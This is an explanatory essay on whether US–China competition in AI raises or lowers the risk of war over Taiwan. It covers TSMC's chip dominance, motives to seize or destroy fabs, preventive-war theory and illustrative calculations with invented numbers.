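# Whether US–China AI competition raises or lowers the risk of war over Taiwan

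## How does the AI competition bear on Taiwan?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy on an island off the Chinese coast. The People's Republic of China claims it as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. On the island, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the chips that train and run the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American companies design most of those chips, and the United States and China now compete for the lead in AI. The dispute over Taiwan is decades older than modern AI, and analysts disagree about how this competition affects the risk of war. Some think it gives Beijing new reasons to attack. Others think it means Beijing would lose more or gain less by attacking, and still others doubt that it matters much compared with the political dispute.

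### The dispute

The dispute over Taiwan dates from the Chinese civil war, when the Communists won the mainland in 1949 and the Nationalist government moved to Taiwan. The island has had its own government, army and currency ever since, and has elected its presidents directly since 1996. Beijing wants what it calls "reunification" and says it would prefer to achieve it peacefully. Taipei says only the people of Taiwan can decide their future. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi Jinping, China's president, told him that mishandling Taiwan would lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*.

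The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, but it is the island's main backer and arms supplier. US law requires it to provide Taiwan with the means to defend itself but does not require it to fight. American presidents have mostly left open whether they would, a policy called strategic ambiguity. This uncertainty should restrain both sides, because Beijing cannot count on the Americans staying away and Taipei cannot count on a rescue if it provokes a war by declaring independence. Xi asked Trump directly at the May summit whether he would defend Taiwan, and Trump, by his own account, replied, "I don't talk about that."

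Other things Trump did that month fit the policy less well. He held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Associated Press, *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China*, Fortune, 2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, insisted that policy had not changed. Jacques deLisle thought that the year's meetings and visits were producing an "unstrategic ambiguity", in which nobody is sure what Washington has committed to (*Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy*, Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026).

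Much of the discussion of when a war might come focuses on 2027. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had instructed the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of its founding. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order. If Burns was right, the order concerns readiness and doesn't set an invasion date, though many people have read it as one. In March 2026 US intelligence agencies said they saw no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification (Liang 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). By the autumn US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). The main reasons Reuters heard, neither of them related to AI, were delays in readiness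 during an anti-corruption campaign in the PLA and Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election.

China could invade Taiwan, blockade it, or use more limited coercion. In an invasion, Chinese troops would cross the strait, land and occupy the island. In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop some or all of Taiwan's trade without a landing. Limited coercion is pressure short of either, such as the live-fire drills that Beijing staged around the island after Washington approved an $11 billion arms sale in December 2025. Like an invasion, a blockade could halt the chip trade, because it could stop chips from leaving and materials from arriving even if every factory stayed intact.

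### Why the chips come from Taiwan

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic behind AI models far faster than an ordinary processor. The best known are Nvidia's data-center chips, which Nvidia designs and pays TSMC to produce. TSMC makes them in its fabs, the factories that turn silicon wafers into chips. AMD, Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators and pay TSMC to make them.

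TSMC held a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung was second with 5.9 percent, according to figures from the Taipei market research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips inside AI accelerators is higher, around 90 percent according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that proposes a treaty to restrict AI development. According to the same paper, most of these chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. TSMC also does the packaging, which joins the logic chip to stacks of fast memory. In 2025 even chips from its new Arizona fab had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick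 (2025) noted in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*.

This concentration will not go away soon. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. But C.C. Wei, the company's chairman, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, and that it takes more than five years to develop a new technology and bring it to high-volume production. Aidan Powers-Riggs and Sam Bresnick, who study China at two Washington research centers, thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

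This supply problem matters more than an ordinary one because AI depends so heavily on compute, the processing power that chips provide. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data on thousands of accelerators at once, and every later use of the model takes more compute. Much of American AI strategy assumes that ever larger quantities of advanced chips will yield ever more capable models, an idea known as scaling. The most advanced systems, known as frontier AI, have mostly come from the companies with the most compute.

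China has plenty of data and, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. But it is short of chips, partly because US export controls limit its purchases of the best accelerators and of the machines that make them. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has named the shortage as his firm's biggest challenge. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, and Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, wrote in September 2026 that the gap had appeared to narrow since May. Taiwan's chips therefore give the United States an advantage, but its size is disputed.

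### AGI and the winner-take-all assumption

A lead of a few months in a useful technology is not normally worth a war, but the stakes look higher to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some of them also make the winner-take-all assumption that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting and decisive advantage. They usually reason that this country could use AGI to improve its economy, weapons and AI research, so its lead would grow faster than a rival could close it.

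Each step is open to challenge. The second country might get there a few months later, perhaps by copying, and an advantage can be large without being decisive. But the assumption can affect the risk of war even if it is false, as long as the people who decide on war believe it or believe that the other side does.

Some people in both parties in Washington have believed that the first country to get advanced AI will have won for good. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar" in 2025, said that neither country could risk the other developing "a decisive advantage" in AI. A former special adviser to President Biden did not want to live in a world where China had AGI and the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance, speaking in Paris in 2025, promised to "close pathways" by which adversaries could gain threatening AI capabilities. Vance's remark is the weakest evidence of the three, since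 one can want to keep a dangerous tool from a rival without believing that the first to get it wins permanently.

It is much less clear whether any of China's top leaders agree. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who collected these American statements, call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near, and they observe that Chinese policy leans towards applying AI in areas such as robotics. If that is right, arguments that depend on Chinese leaders believing in a decisive AI breakthrough are weaker than those that depend only on Americans believing in one.

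### Six ways AI could change the risk

The effect of AI competition on the risk of war is the difference between the actual world and one with the same dispute over Taiwan but no AI race. Alarming facts about the Taiwan Strait therefore prove little about AI unless they would have been different without that competition. Without the race, Beijing would still claim the island, the PLA would still be modernizing and Taiwan would still vote in 2028. The 2027 order would very probably exist too, since Burns described it only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the race had barely started. TSMC would still lead the industry, because phones and ordinary servers also need advanced chips. But the race has changed where TSMC's revenue comes from. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 66 percent of it in the second quarter of 2026, against 22 percent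 for smartphones.

The comparison also puts the sceptics' point in its place. Hsiao, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing's interest in unification exists independently of any economic benefit the island could bring, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who worry more about AI, agree that politics comes first. That limits how much AI can matter. It doesn't show that AI matters little, because a secondary motive can still tip a decision that is close. AI could enter such a decision in six ways:

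1. The seizure motive is a reason to attack in order to use Taiwan's fabs. It raises the risk only if Chinese leaders think they could run captured fabs, and these need a continuing supply of American and allied equipment, which Washington would presumably cut off, as a writer argued in 2023 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*. Hsiao adds that Chinese regulators are weighing a ban on the use of overseas fabs by companies such as Huawei, an odd step if Xi's real aim were to capture those fabs.

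2. The denial motive is a reason to attack in order to stop a rival from using the fabs, and for that purpose it does not matter whether they survive or whether China could run them. It pushes the risk up, most of all if Beijing comes to believe that the United States is close to a lead it could never recover from. This is the danger that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick have chiefly in mind.

3. An attack would also cost China the chips that it buys from Taiwan itself. The claim that the world's need for these chips, China's included, deters an attack is known as the silicon shield, and it pushes the risk down. But export controls already keep the best accelerators from Chinese buyers, so in the case of AI chips China has less to lose than it would have in a world without the race.

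4. AI could change the timing of a decision. It might produce a closing window, a period in which a state thinks it can act on better terms than it will have later: once TSMC's plants abroad can supply more of what American companies need, cutting off Taiwan will hurt the United States less, which is an argument for moving early. If Beijing instead expects its own chips and models to catch up, it has a reason to wait.

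5. Washington may become more willing to fight, because the more American AI relies on Taiwan, the more the United States loses if the island falls. If Beijing sees this and believes it, the risk goes down, and Hsiao thinks the race has in fact raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The trouble is that the denial motive grows out of the same dependence, so a change that makes the island better defended also makes it a more tempting target.

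6. The race could sour relations in general. China has answered American technology restrictions with export controls on rare earth metals, and the US intelligence agencies, in the March 2026 assessment that GDN Online quoted, wrote that Beijing sees an American attempt to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise; a government with that suspicion is likely to take the next arms sale or chip rule badly, which pushes the risk up. AI also gives the two governments something to cooperate on: on 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued new limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI compute in overseas data centers, and three days later Xi proposed to Trump that they work more closely on AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence in Meeting With Xi*.

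## If AGI decides who leads the world, are Taiwan's fabs worth seizing or destroying?

A government that expected AGI to decide who leads the world would have stronger motives both to seize Taiwan's fabs and to deny them to a rival. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash make the same distinction in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves or to keep a rival from gaining them.

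China would need to fight differently to use Taiwan's fabs than to deny them to the United States. To use them, it would have to capture them intact, with their staff, power and supplies, and then hold the island. To deny them, it would need only missiles or a blockade, and even a failed invasion would be enough if it wrecked the fabs. So evidence against one motive may not weaken the other.

### Why captured fabs would be of little use

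Unlike oil fields and farmland, chip factories don't keep most of their value when they are seized by force. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), an essay for the military-affairs site War on the Rocks, explains why. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. ASML depends on two German firms, Trumpf for light sources and Zeiss for optics. The software for designing chips is overwhelmingly American, and specialty chemicals come from Japan. If one of these suppliers refused to deal with a fab's new owner, the most advanced production would eventually stop. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly developed a kill switch that can remotely disable the most advanced machines.

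Pham and Scholten acknowledge that if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favor an invasion, because China could take the fabs, run them and jump straight to the technological frontier. The case against seizure therefore depends more on TSMC's foreign suppliers than on TSMC itself. Taiwanese officials have made the same argument. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that China could get hold of the "golden hen" and still get no golden eggs, as Tom's Hardware reported. He had an obvious interest in Beijing believing this, but TSMC does depend on foreign suppliers.

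A leading-edge fab also depends on its engineers' know-how, and under occupation some of them would leave, refuse to work or work badly.

If Beijing is willing to wait, it might still want the fabs' extreme ultraviolet machines so that it can take them apart and learn to build its own. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working machine of its own before 2030, and captured examples might bring that date forward. But leaders who expect AGI to settle the race within a few years would have little use for a fab that may not run properly until the race is over. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script*, an anonymous commentary and so a weak source, goes further and predicts that by the time China moves on Taiwan, it will no longer need TSMC's assets to catch up. That is a bullish guess about Chinese chipmaking, but if it is right, catching up would also weaken the motive to seize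 fabs that China can't run while it is far behind.

Pham and Scholten conclude that the whole network of suppliers deters war, and they call it a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. Much of this protection fails if China's aim is to deny Taiwan's chips to its rivals, because disabled fabs would serve that aim and a kill switch would disable them without bombing. China could still be deterred by the harm to its own chip industry, which also needs foreign machines and software. Pham and Scholten think the threat of losing these could deter a blockade as well as an invasion, if Western governments make clear in advance which actions would lead them to cut off supply.

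### The argument for destroying them

Ben Thompson made the denial argument in *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson pointed out that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons, and wondered whether Amodei wanted a similar monopoly in AI. He argued that American AI depends on plants in Taiwan that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion, and that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would change to "taking TSMC off of the board".

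This argument takes up a few paragraphs of an article mostly about whether TSMC invests enough. Thompson had already made it at more length in February 2025, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He wrote there that Beijing has had good reason to wait, because its military and manufacturing position improves each year. The prospect of American military AI running on Taiwanese chips that China can't get would remove that reason. In both articles he works out what a rational Beijing would do, but he offers no evidence that Chinese leaders reason this way.

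American strategists worry about the same dependence. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an invasion of Taiwan could reverse the West's advantage in AI chips. That is a warning about what America would lose. It becomes an argument about Beijing's motives only with some further premises, and the full chain looks like this:

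- AGI gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage.
- Reaching AGI and using it takes enormous amounts of compute.
- American compute depends on Taiwan.
- The loss of Taiwan's output would set American AI back more than Chinese AI.
- Beijing's leaders believe all of this.

Only the last premise can influence Beijing directly, but whether the others are true matters indirectly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises treating China as a competent observer with advanced espionage, which American security probably can't stop from following technical progress inside American AI projects. Beijing's beliefs about American AI should therefore bear some relation to the facts.

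### Testing the links

The claim that AGI would bring a decisive advantage is a forecast that nobody can test yet. Its best-known version is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that with luck America would find itself in "an all-out race with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and without luck in "an all-out war". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which he neither commissioned nor endorsed, he expected AGI by about 2027 and, about a year later, vastly superhuman AI that would bring a decisive military advantage by speeding up every field of science and technology. The weakest step in this argument is the one from faster science to military dominance, because armies would still have to build, test and field whatever the AI invents, and China's nuclear missiles do not have to be the best in the world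 to deter an attack.

Beijing would see even a decisive American lead as grounds for war only if it expected Washington to use that lead against China. Leaders go to war over threats to their country's survival much more readily than over lost markets. A suspicious reader could find evidence of such intent in American documents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several, including a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win. The paper itself argues that the two countries are not yet in a race to AGI.

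The premise about compute is supported by the record of frontier AI, but it matters greatly whether one counts new chips or chips already in use. An attack on TSMC would stop the supply of new chips, while the accelerators in American data centers would keep working. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent, though the Federal Reserve has called these figures uncertain. On those figures, the United States has almost five times as much as China. If deliveries stopped everywhere, China would have to add about four times its present stock from its own fabs just to catch up.

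So an attack would at first stop the American lead from growing, then shrink it only slowly. It would do more damage if AGI were further away, because American companies have been adding compute so fast that a few years without new chips would leave them with far less than they would otherwise have had. If AGI were only months away, the chips they already had might be enough to reach it. Beijing would therefore have to attack well before a decisive breakthrough, when there was still little evidence that one was coming.

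America's dependence on Taiwan is the strongest part of the argument, since Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect it to last until at least 2030. Intel could take over some of the chip production in an emergency, and Thompson estimated in 2025 that it was only a few years behind TSMC, but AI is advancing fast enough that a gap of a few years matters.

It is harder to say whether the United States would lose more than China. Thompson thought it would, because Chinese companies were learning to manage with Huawei's Ascend accelerators and unusually efficient models, while the American AI economy relied completely on TSMC. But Chinese companies are still customers for chips made by TSMC. Pham and Scholten note that by June 2026 Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful accelerator that TSMC makes, to about ten of them. An attack on the fabs would end those deliveries too.

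The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that China's leaders take AGI seriously. The IAPS analysis finds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers generally are likely to dismiss AGI as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. It adds that this complacency may lower the risk of preventive war, though it is dangerous in other ways.

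If this is right, better-informed leaders could make war more likely, so warning governments about powerful AI could add to the risk. The newsletter Import AI raised this problem when it covered the RAND paper. It summarized the paper's answer on whether the race raises the risk of war as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI", and asked whether policymakers are better off knowing. Estimates of the danger vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his at the low end. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, suggests that a war could start for reasons other than AI before either side takes AGI seriously. Such a war could still wreck the fabs, and AI development with them.

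### Cheaper ways to keep up

Even if Beijing believes every step of this argument, it doesn't follow that it should attack, because there are ways to stop the United States from getting too far ahead that would harm China much less.

Chinese spies could steal the models. A model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what it can do, fit on ordinary storage devices, and a rival who copied them would avoid the cost of training. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, though honest research could explain that as well as theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, says that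 such theft could let rivals close technological gaps rapidly "at minimal cost" and erase part of the lead that American investment had bought.

Companies can also learn from a rival's model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. They can buy the chips Washington licenses and smuggle some of the others. The legal penalties have been small compared with the losses a war would bring. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker, pleaded guilty in 2020 in a case over designs from the American company Micron and paid a $60 million fine. Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese state-owned firm in the same case, was acquitted in 2024.

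This objection seems to defeat the denial argument in most circumstances. But these methods help China without slowing America, and if compute is as decisive as the argument assumes, they may not help China enough. A stolen model still needs chips to run on. If the advantage of AGI comes from running huge numbers of copies as researchers, a China with a fifth of America's compute could run only about a fifth as many copies, even with identical weights. So if compute is decisive enough to make the fabs a tempting target, theft is also a poorer substitute for attacking them.

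Sabotage would slow the Americans down directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that cyberattacks probably would not be enough, and that strikes on data centers would be attacks on a nuclear-armed state. It adds that a government might take that risk anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, with AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict. Players of such a game start from the premise that superintelligence is coming, so the results are poor evidence of whether real leaders would believe it.

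In that kind of emergency, Taiwan would be the wrong target because the chips that mattered would already be in American data centers. Destroying the fabs makes sense only for leaders who are convinced years in advance that AGI will decide who leads the world, and who also expect espionage, smuggling and their own engineers to fall short. Even they might hold back if they thought China had a good chance of winning the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* treats this as one possible reason for China not to attack the United States, though it would apply only if the race were dangerously close.

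### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the winner-take-all assumption matters. For Beijing, a peaceful future in which the two countries stay roughly level scores 0, and a war over Taiwan scores −60, net of any political gain from taking the island. The United States getting far ahead scores −10 for a sceptical Beijing, which regards AI as one useful technology among many, and −200 for a Beijing that makes the winner-take-all assumption. The percentages, also invented, are the chances that the United States gets far ahead under each policy.

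| Beijing's policy | Chance that the US gets far ahead | Score for a sceptical Beijing | Score for a winner-take-all Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and do nothing special | 50% | −5 | −100 |
| Wait, and spy, smuggle and copy | 20% | −2 | −40 |
| Attack to stop the fabs | 10% | −61 | −80 |

Each score is the chance multiplied by the loss, with the 60 points for war added in the last row. For the winner-take-all Beijing, an attack scores 60 + (10% × 200) = 80 points of loss, which is better than doing nothing, as Thompson argues. But spying and copying score only 40, so even this Beijing stays at peace. It would switch to war if those methods left America more than a 40 percent chance of getting far ahead, because 40 percent of 200 is 80. The sceptical Beijing would never switch on these numbers. Even if America were certain to get far ahead, it would lose only 10 points by waiting, against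 61 by attacking.

The political dispute over Taiwan affects Beijing's choice by changing the net cost of war. If Beijing came to want the island much more, or to expect a much easier victory, that cost could fall from 60 points to 15. The winner-take-all Beijing would then attack, because it would lose 35 points by attacking and 40 by spying and copying. The sceptical Beijing would still wait, since attacking would raise its loss from 2 points to 16. With the other numbers unchanged, the sceptical Beijing attacks only when the net cost of war is below 1 point, and the winner-take-all Beijing when it is below 20. Without an AI race, the threshold would be 0. In this example, then, the race would lead a government that makes the winner-take-all assumption to fight a war with a net cost between 0 and 20 points, which it would not fight otherwise.

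## Could fear of falling behind in AI lead Beijing to act sooner?

A government that would rather not fight this year may start a war anyway if it expects to be much weaker relative to its rival in five years. Political scientists call this preventive war. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would leave their country permanently behind, they would have this kind of motive to attack Taiwan early.

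### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments can nearly always find a peaceful deal that leaves both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons they sometimes fail to reach one. First, each government has an incentive to hide or exaggerate its strength and resolve, so the two may misjudge each other. Second, both may see a good deal but not trust each other to keep it, because no authority above states can enforce their promises. Political scientists call this second reason a commitment problem, and Fearon traced preventive war to it.

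A state that is growing stronger than its rival would like to promise the rival fair treatment in the future so that the rival leaves it alone now. But both governments know that the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, whether or not it expects an attack. For Beijing, that peace might put Taiwan permanently out of reach and let Washington set the terms on much else.

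Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thought it hard to argue that this fear alone caused the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But he thought it made Berlin much more willing to risk war, and he cited the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war on their own. If AI ever contributes to a war over Taiwan, it will probably be as one cause among several.

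In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that major wars typically began with a militarily dominant state that expected a deep decline it couldn't stop by other means. In his view, the danger is greatest when that state leads in armed strength but trails in the economic resources that produce future strength, as Germany trailed Russia. China fits this pattern only in part, because it doesn't dominate the world militarily and its power has been rising for decades. But if compute decides future strength, China looks a little more like Germany in 1914, because its military is growing fast while it has about a fifth of the compute the US has.

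Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), finds that expected decline must be large and rapid to cause war. The rising state can offer the declining state everything in dispute today and a share of the future. But it can't credibly promise so large a share that, once strong, it would do better by fighting than by keeping its promise. The declining state fights if the most the rising state can credibly offer is worth less to it than a war now.

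### How large the decline must be

A simplified version of Powell's condition needs only four numbers. Set the value of the prize, control of Taiwan, at 1 and measure the costs of war on the same scale. Ignore any bargain that the two sides could strike today, which matters little if both care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Beijing then fights now if:

*chance of winning now − chance of winning later > China's cost of war + the other side's cost of war*

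The condition includes the other side's cost because Taiwan and the United States will also want to avoid a later war, so Beijing can expect them to concede something. Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning today, and war would cost China 0.10 and the other side 0.15. A war now is then worth 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40 to Beijing. If Beijing's chance will fall to 0.3, the other side can expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a later war and would concede up to 0.45 to avoid it. Beijing does better by waiting, since 0.45 is more than 0.40. If its chance will fall to 0.2, the other side would concede at most 0.35, and Beijing does better by fighting now. Both results match the condition, since the fall of 0.2 in the first case is less than the joint costs of 0.25 and the fall of 0.3 in the second is more.

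These numbers are invented, and Beijing's own estimates are what matter, but some consequences of the condition hold for other numbers too. Beijing's chance of winning can't fall by more than its starting value. If Chinese leaders gave themselves only a 0.2 chance today and joint costs were 0.25, no expected decline could justify attacking now. Doubts about the PLA's readiness therefore protect Taiwan even if Beijing is terrified of American AI. High expected costs have the same effect. If leaders think a war could well turn nuclear, the joint costs may exceed 1, and then no decline would be large enough.

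The economist Samuel Hammond told a House committee hearing in September 2025 that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would spark a global depression. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan*, which reported on the hearing, suggested that Beijing might accept a depression if it emerged far stronger. This is possible in principle, but a depression would add to both sides' losses, so Beijing would have to expect a correspondingly larger decline if it waited. The article also assumed that a takeover could give China a lasting advantage in AI, which is doubtful if China can't run the captured fabs.

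The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose Beijing's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over six years, by 0.05 a year. The total fall is larger than the joint costs of war, but Beijing need not attack, because waiting another year lowers its chance by only 0.05 and the two sides can adjust their bargain as the balance shifts. If the balance shifted suddenly, they would have no time to adjust.

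War becomes much easier to justify if Beijing is convinced that it will have to fight for Taiwan sooner or later. It would then suffer the damage of war either way, so even a fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45 would favor fighting now. The AI race is therefore less dangerous while Beijing hopes for peaceful unification, because only a large and sudden fall in that chance would make war worthwhile.

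### Trends that pull in opposite directions

In an August 2025 article, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick made the fullest case that AI gives Beijing a reason to act sooner. They began with two things that had long held Beijing back, the prospect that American forces would defend Taiwan and the belief that Taiwan's people might eventually accept a political settlement under pressure. Both have weakened because the Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, China's modernization has shifted the military balance across the strait in its favor, and political dysfunction in Washington has raised doubts about whether the United States would fight.

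AI adds to this because the American lead depends on Taiwanese chips that China mostly can't buy. The head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged in 2024 that China's computing power was limited, and DeepSeek had to delay a model for lack of it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected the gap to grow as new generations of American chips came out, unless Washington relaxed its controls further. If Chinese leaders decided that the United States was nearing a breakthrough and their own approach wasn't good enough, they might try to slow the Americans down, as Washington has tried to slow them. An attack on Taiwan would both pursue unification and level the AI competition.

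On this account, Beijing's time to act is while American companies still depend on Taiwan. TSMC's plants in Arizona will gradually reduce the damage that an attack could do to American AI, and Beijing's leverage in other areas, such as rare earth metals, may shrink too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also pointed to the political calendar. The PLA's deadline to be ready is 2027. The Communist Party congress late that year may be Xi Jinping's last as leader, and so his last chance to settle the Taiwan question on his terms. In 2028 the United States will be absorbed in a presidential election, and Taiwan may re-elect a president whom Beijing has called a "peace destroyer". These dates roughly coincide with Silicon Valley's predictions of AGI within a few years.

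Powers-Riggs and Bresnick had serious reservations of their own, besides their view that politics comes first because the party has staked its legitimacy on settling the issue. They noted that China's economy is fragile, with high youth unemployment, a troubled property market and falling investor confidence, and that corruption scandals and limited combat experience cast doubt on the PLA. Beijing may also be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown. It is investing in language models but also trying other approaches, such as "brain-inspired" AI. They predicted more pressure to act if Beijing came to think it was falling irrevocably behind, but they did not predict a war.

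The congress and both elections would take place without any AI race, so their timing is little evidence that AI would lead Beijing to act sooner. One of those dates seems to have given Beijing a reason to wait so far, since it reportedly wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The parts of the argument that depend on AI are the Arizona plants and the fear of a breakthrough.

The Arizona plants change what a war would be worth, even if Beijing's chance of winning stays the same. Suppose that Beijing values the harm to American AI at 0.1 today and expects it to be worth nothing once the United States can do without Taiwan. Beijing loses that 0.1 by waiting, so its chance of winning needs to fall by only 0.15 instead of 0.25 before war becomes worthwhile. This is a real push towards acting early. But the change is slow, since TSMC still expects to build many of its most advanced fabs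 in Taiwan, and a window that closes over five years or more gives Beijing much less reason to hurry than one that might close next spring. (Arizona may also affect how willing Washington is to fight for the island.)

The American lead in AI is a greater worry for Beijing if it expects the lead to turn into military strength. Beijing's chance of winning would fall far only if AI made the United States much better at defending Taiwan, for example through large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. American compute is growing fast, but Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and the PLA is adding AI to its own autonomous systems and operational planning. So it isn't obvious which side AI will favor in the strait, let alone that it will favor the Americans by a large margin.

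China's military growth and its progress in making chips both give Beijing reason to wait. If the PLA gets stronger every year relative to the forces defending Taiwan, Beijing's chance of winning rises even without help from its AI companies. If Huawei and other Chinese firms close part of the gap in chips, Beijing has less reason to fear the American lead.

Suppose that without the AI race, Beijing would expect its chance of winning to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as its forces improve. With joint costs of 0.25, it fights now only if it expects its later chance to be below 0.25. The race would therefore have to lower that later chance by more than 0.35, or by more than 0.25 if the harm to American AI from fighting now is worth 0.1 to Beijing. That is a large effect for a technology whose military value nobody has yet measured. The required effect is smaller if Chinese military progress has already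 stalled.

### How much time an attack would buy

American companies would keep the chips they already have after an attack on TSMC, so the closer AGI is, the less an attack would delay it. This limits Beijing's motive to attack in order to deny the United States chips.

In another example with invented numbers, American compute doubles every year, and better learning algorithms also double what each chip can do every year. AGI arrives once the two together have improved by some fixed amount. An attack cuts off all new chips for five years, after which compute grows at its old pace again. Algorithms keep improving throughout.

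| AGI arrives without an attack | AGI arrives after an attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| In 6 months | In 1 year | 6 months |
| In 2 years | In 4 years | 2 years |
| In 10 years | In 12½ years | 2½ years |

If AGI is six months away, the attack gives Beijing only six more months, which is hardly worth a war. American companies could also shorten the delay by moving chips from serving customers to research. If AGI is two years away, the attack gives China four years to catch up instead of two. If AGI is ten years away, the attack delays it by two and a half years, not much longer than in the two-year case. Beijing could get the same delay by attacking in five years, if the United States still depended on Taiwan then. So it would have little reason to attack today for the sake of AI, and waiting would give it five years in which its own chips might improve or the dispute might ease.

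The table leaves out the chips that Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plants would keep making, which would shorten the delay. It also leaves out the effect on algorithm research, which uses a lot of compute and would probably slow down too, lengthening the delay. Nor does it include the harm to China's own AI companies. Whatever the exact figures, the denial motive is strongest if AGI is a few years away, close enough to be urgent but far enough off for the missing chips to matter.

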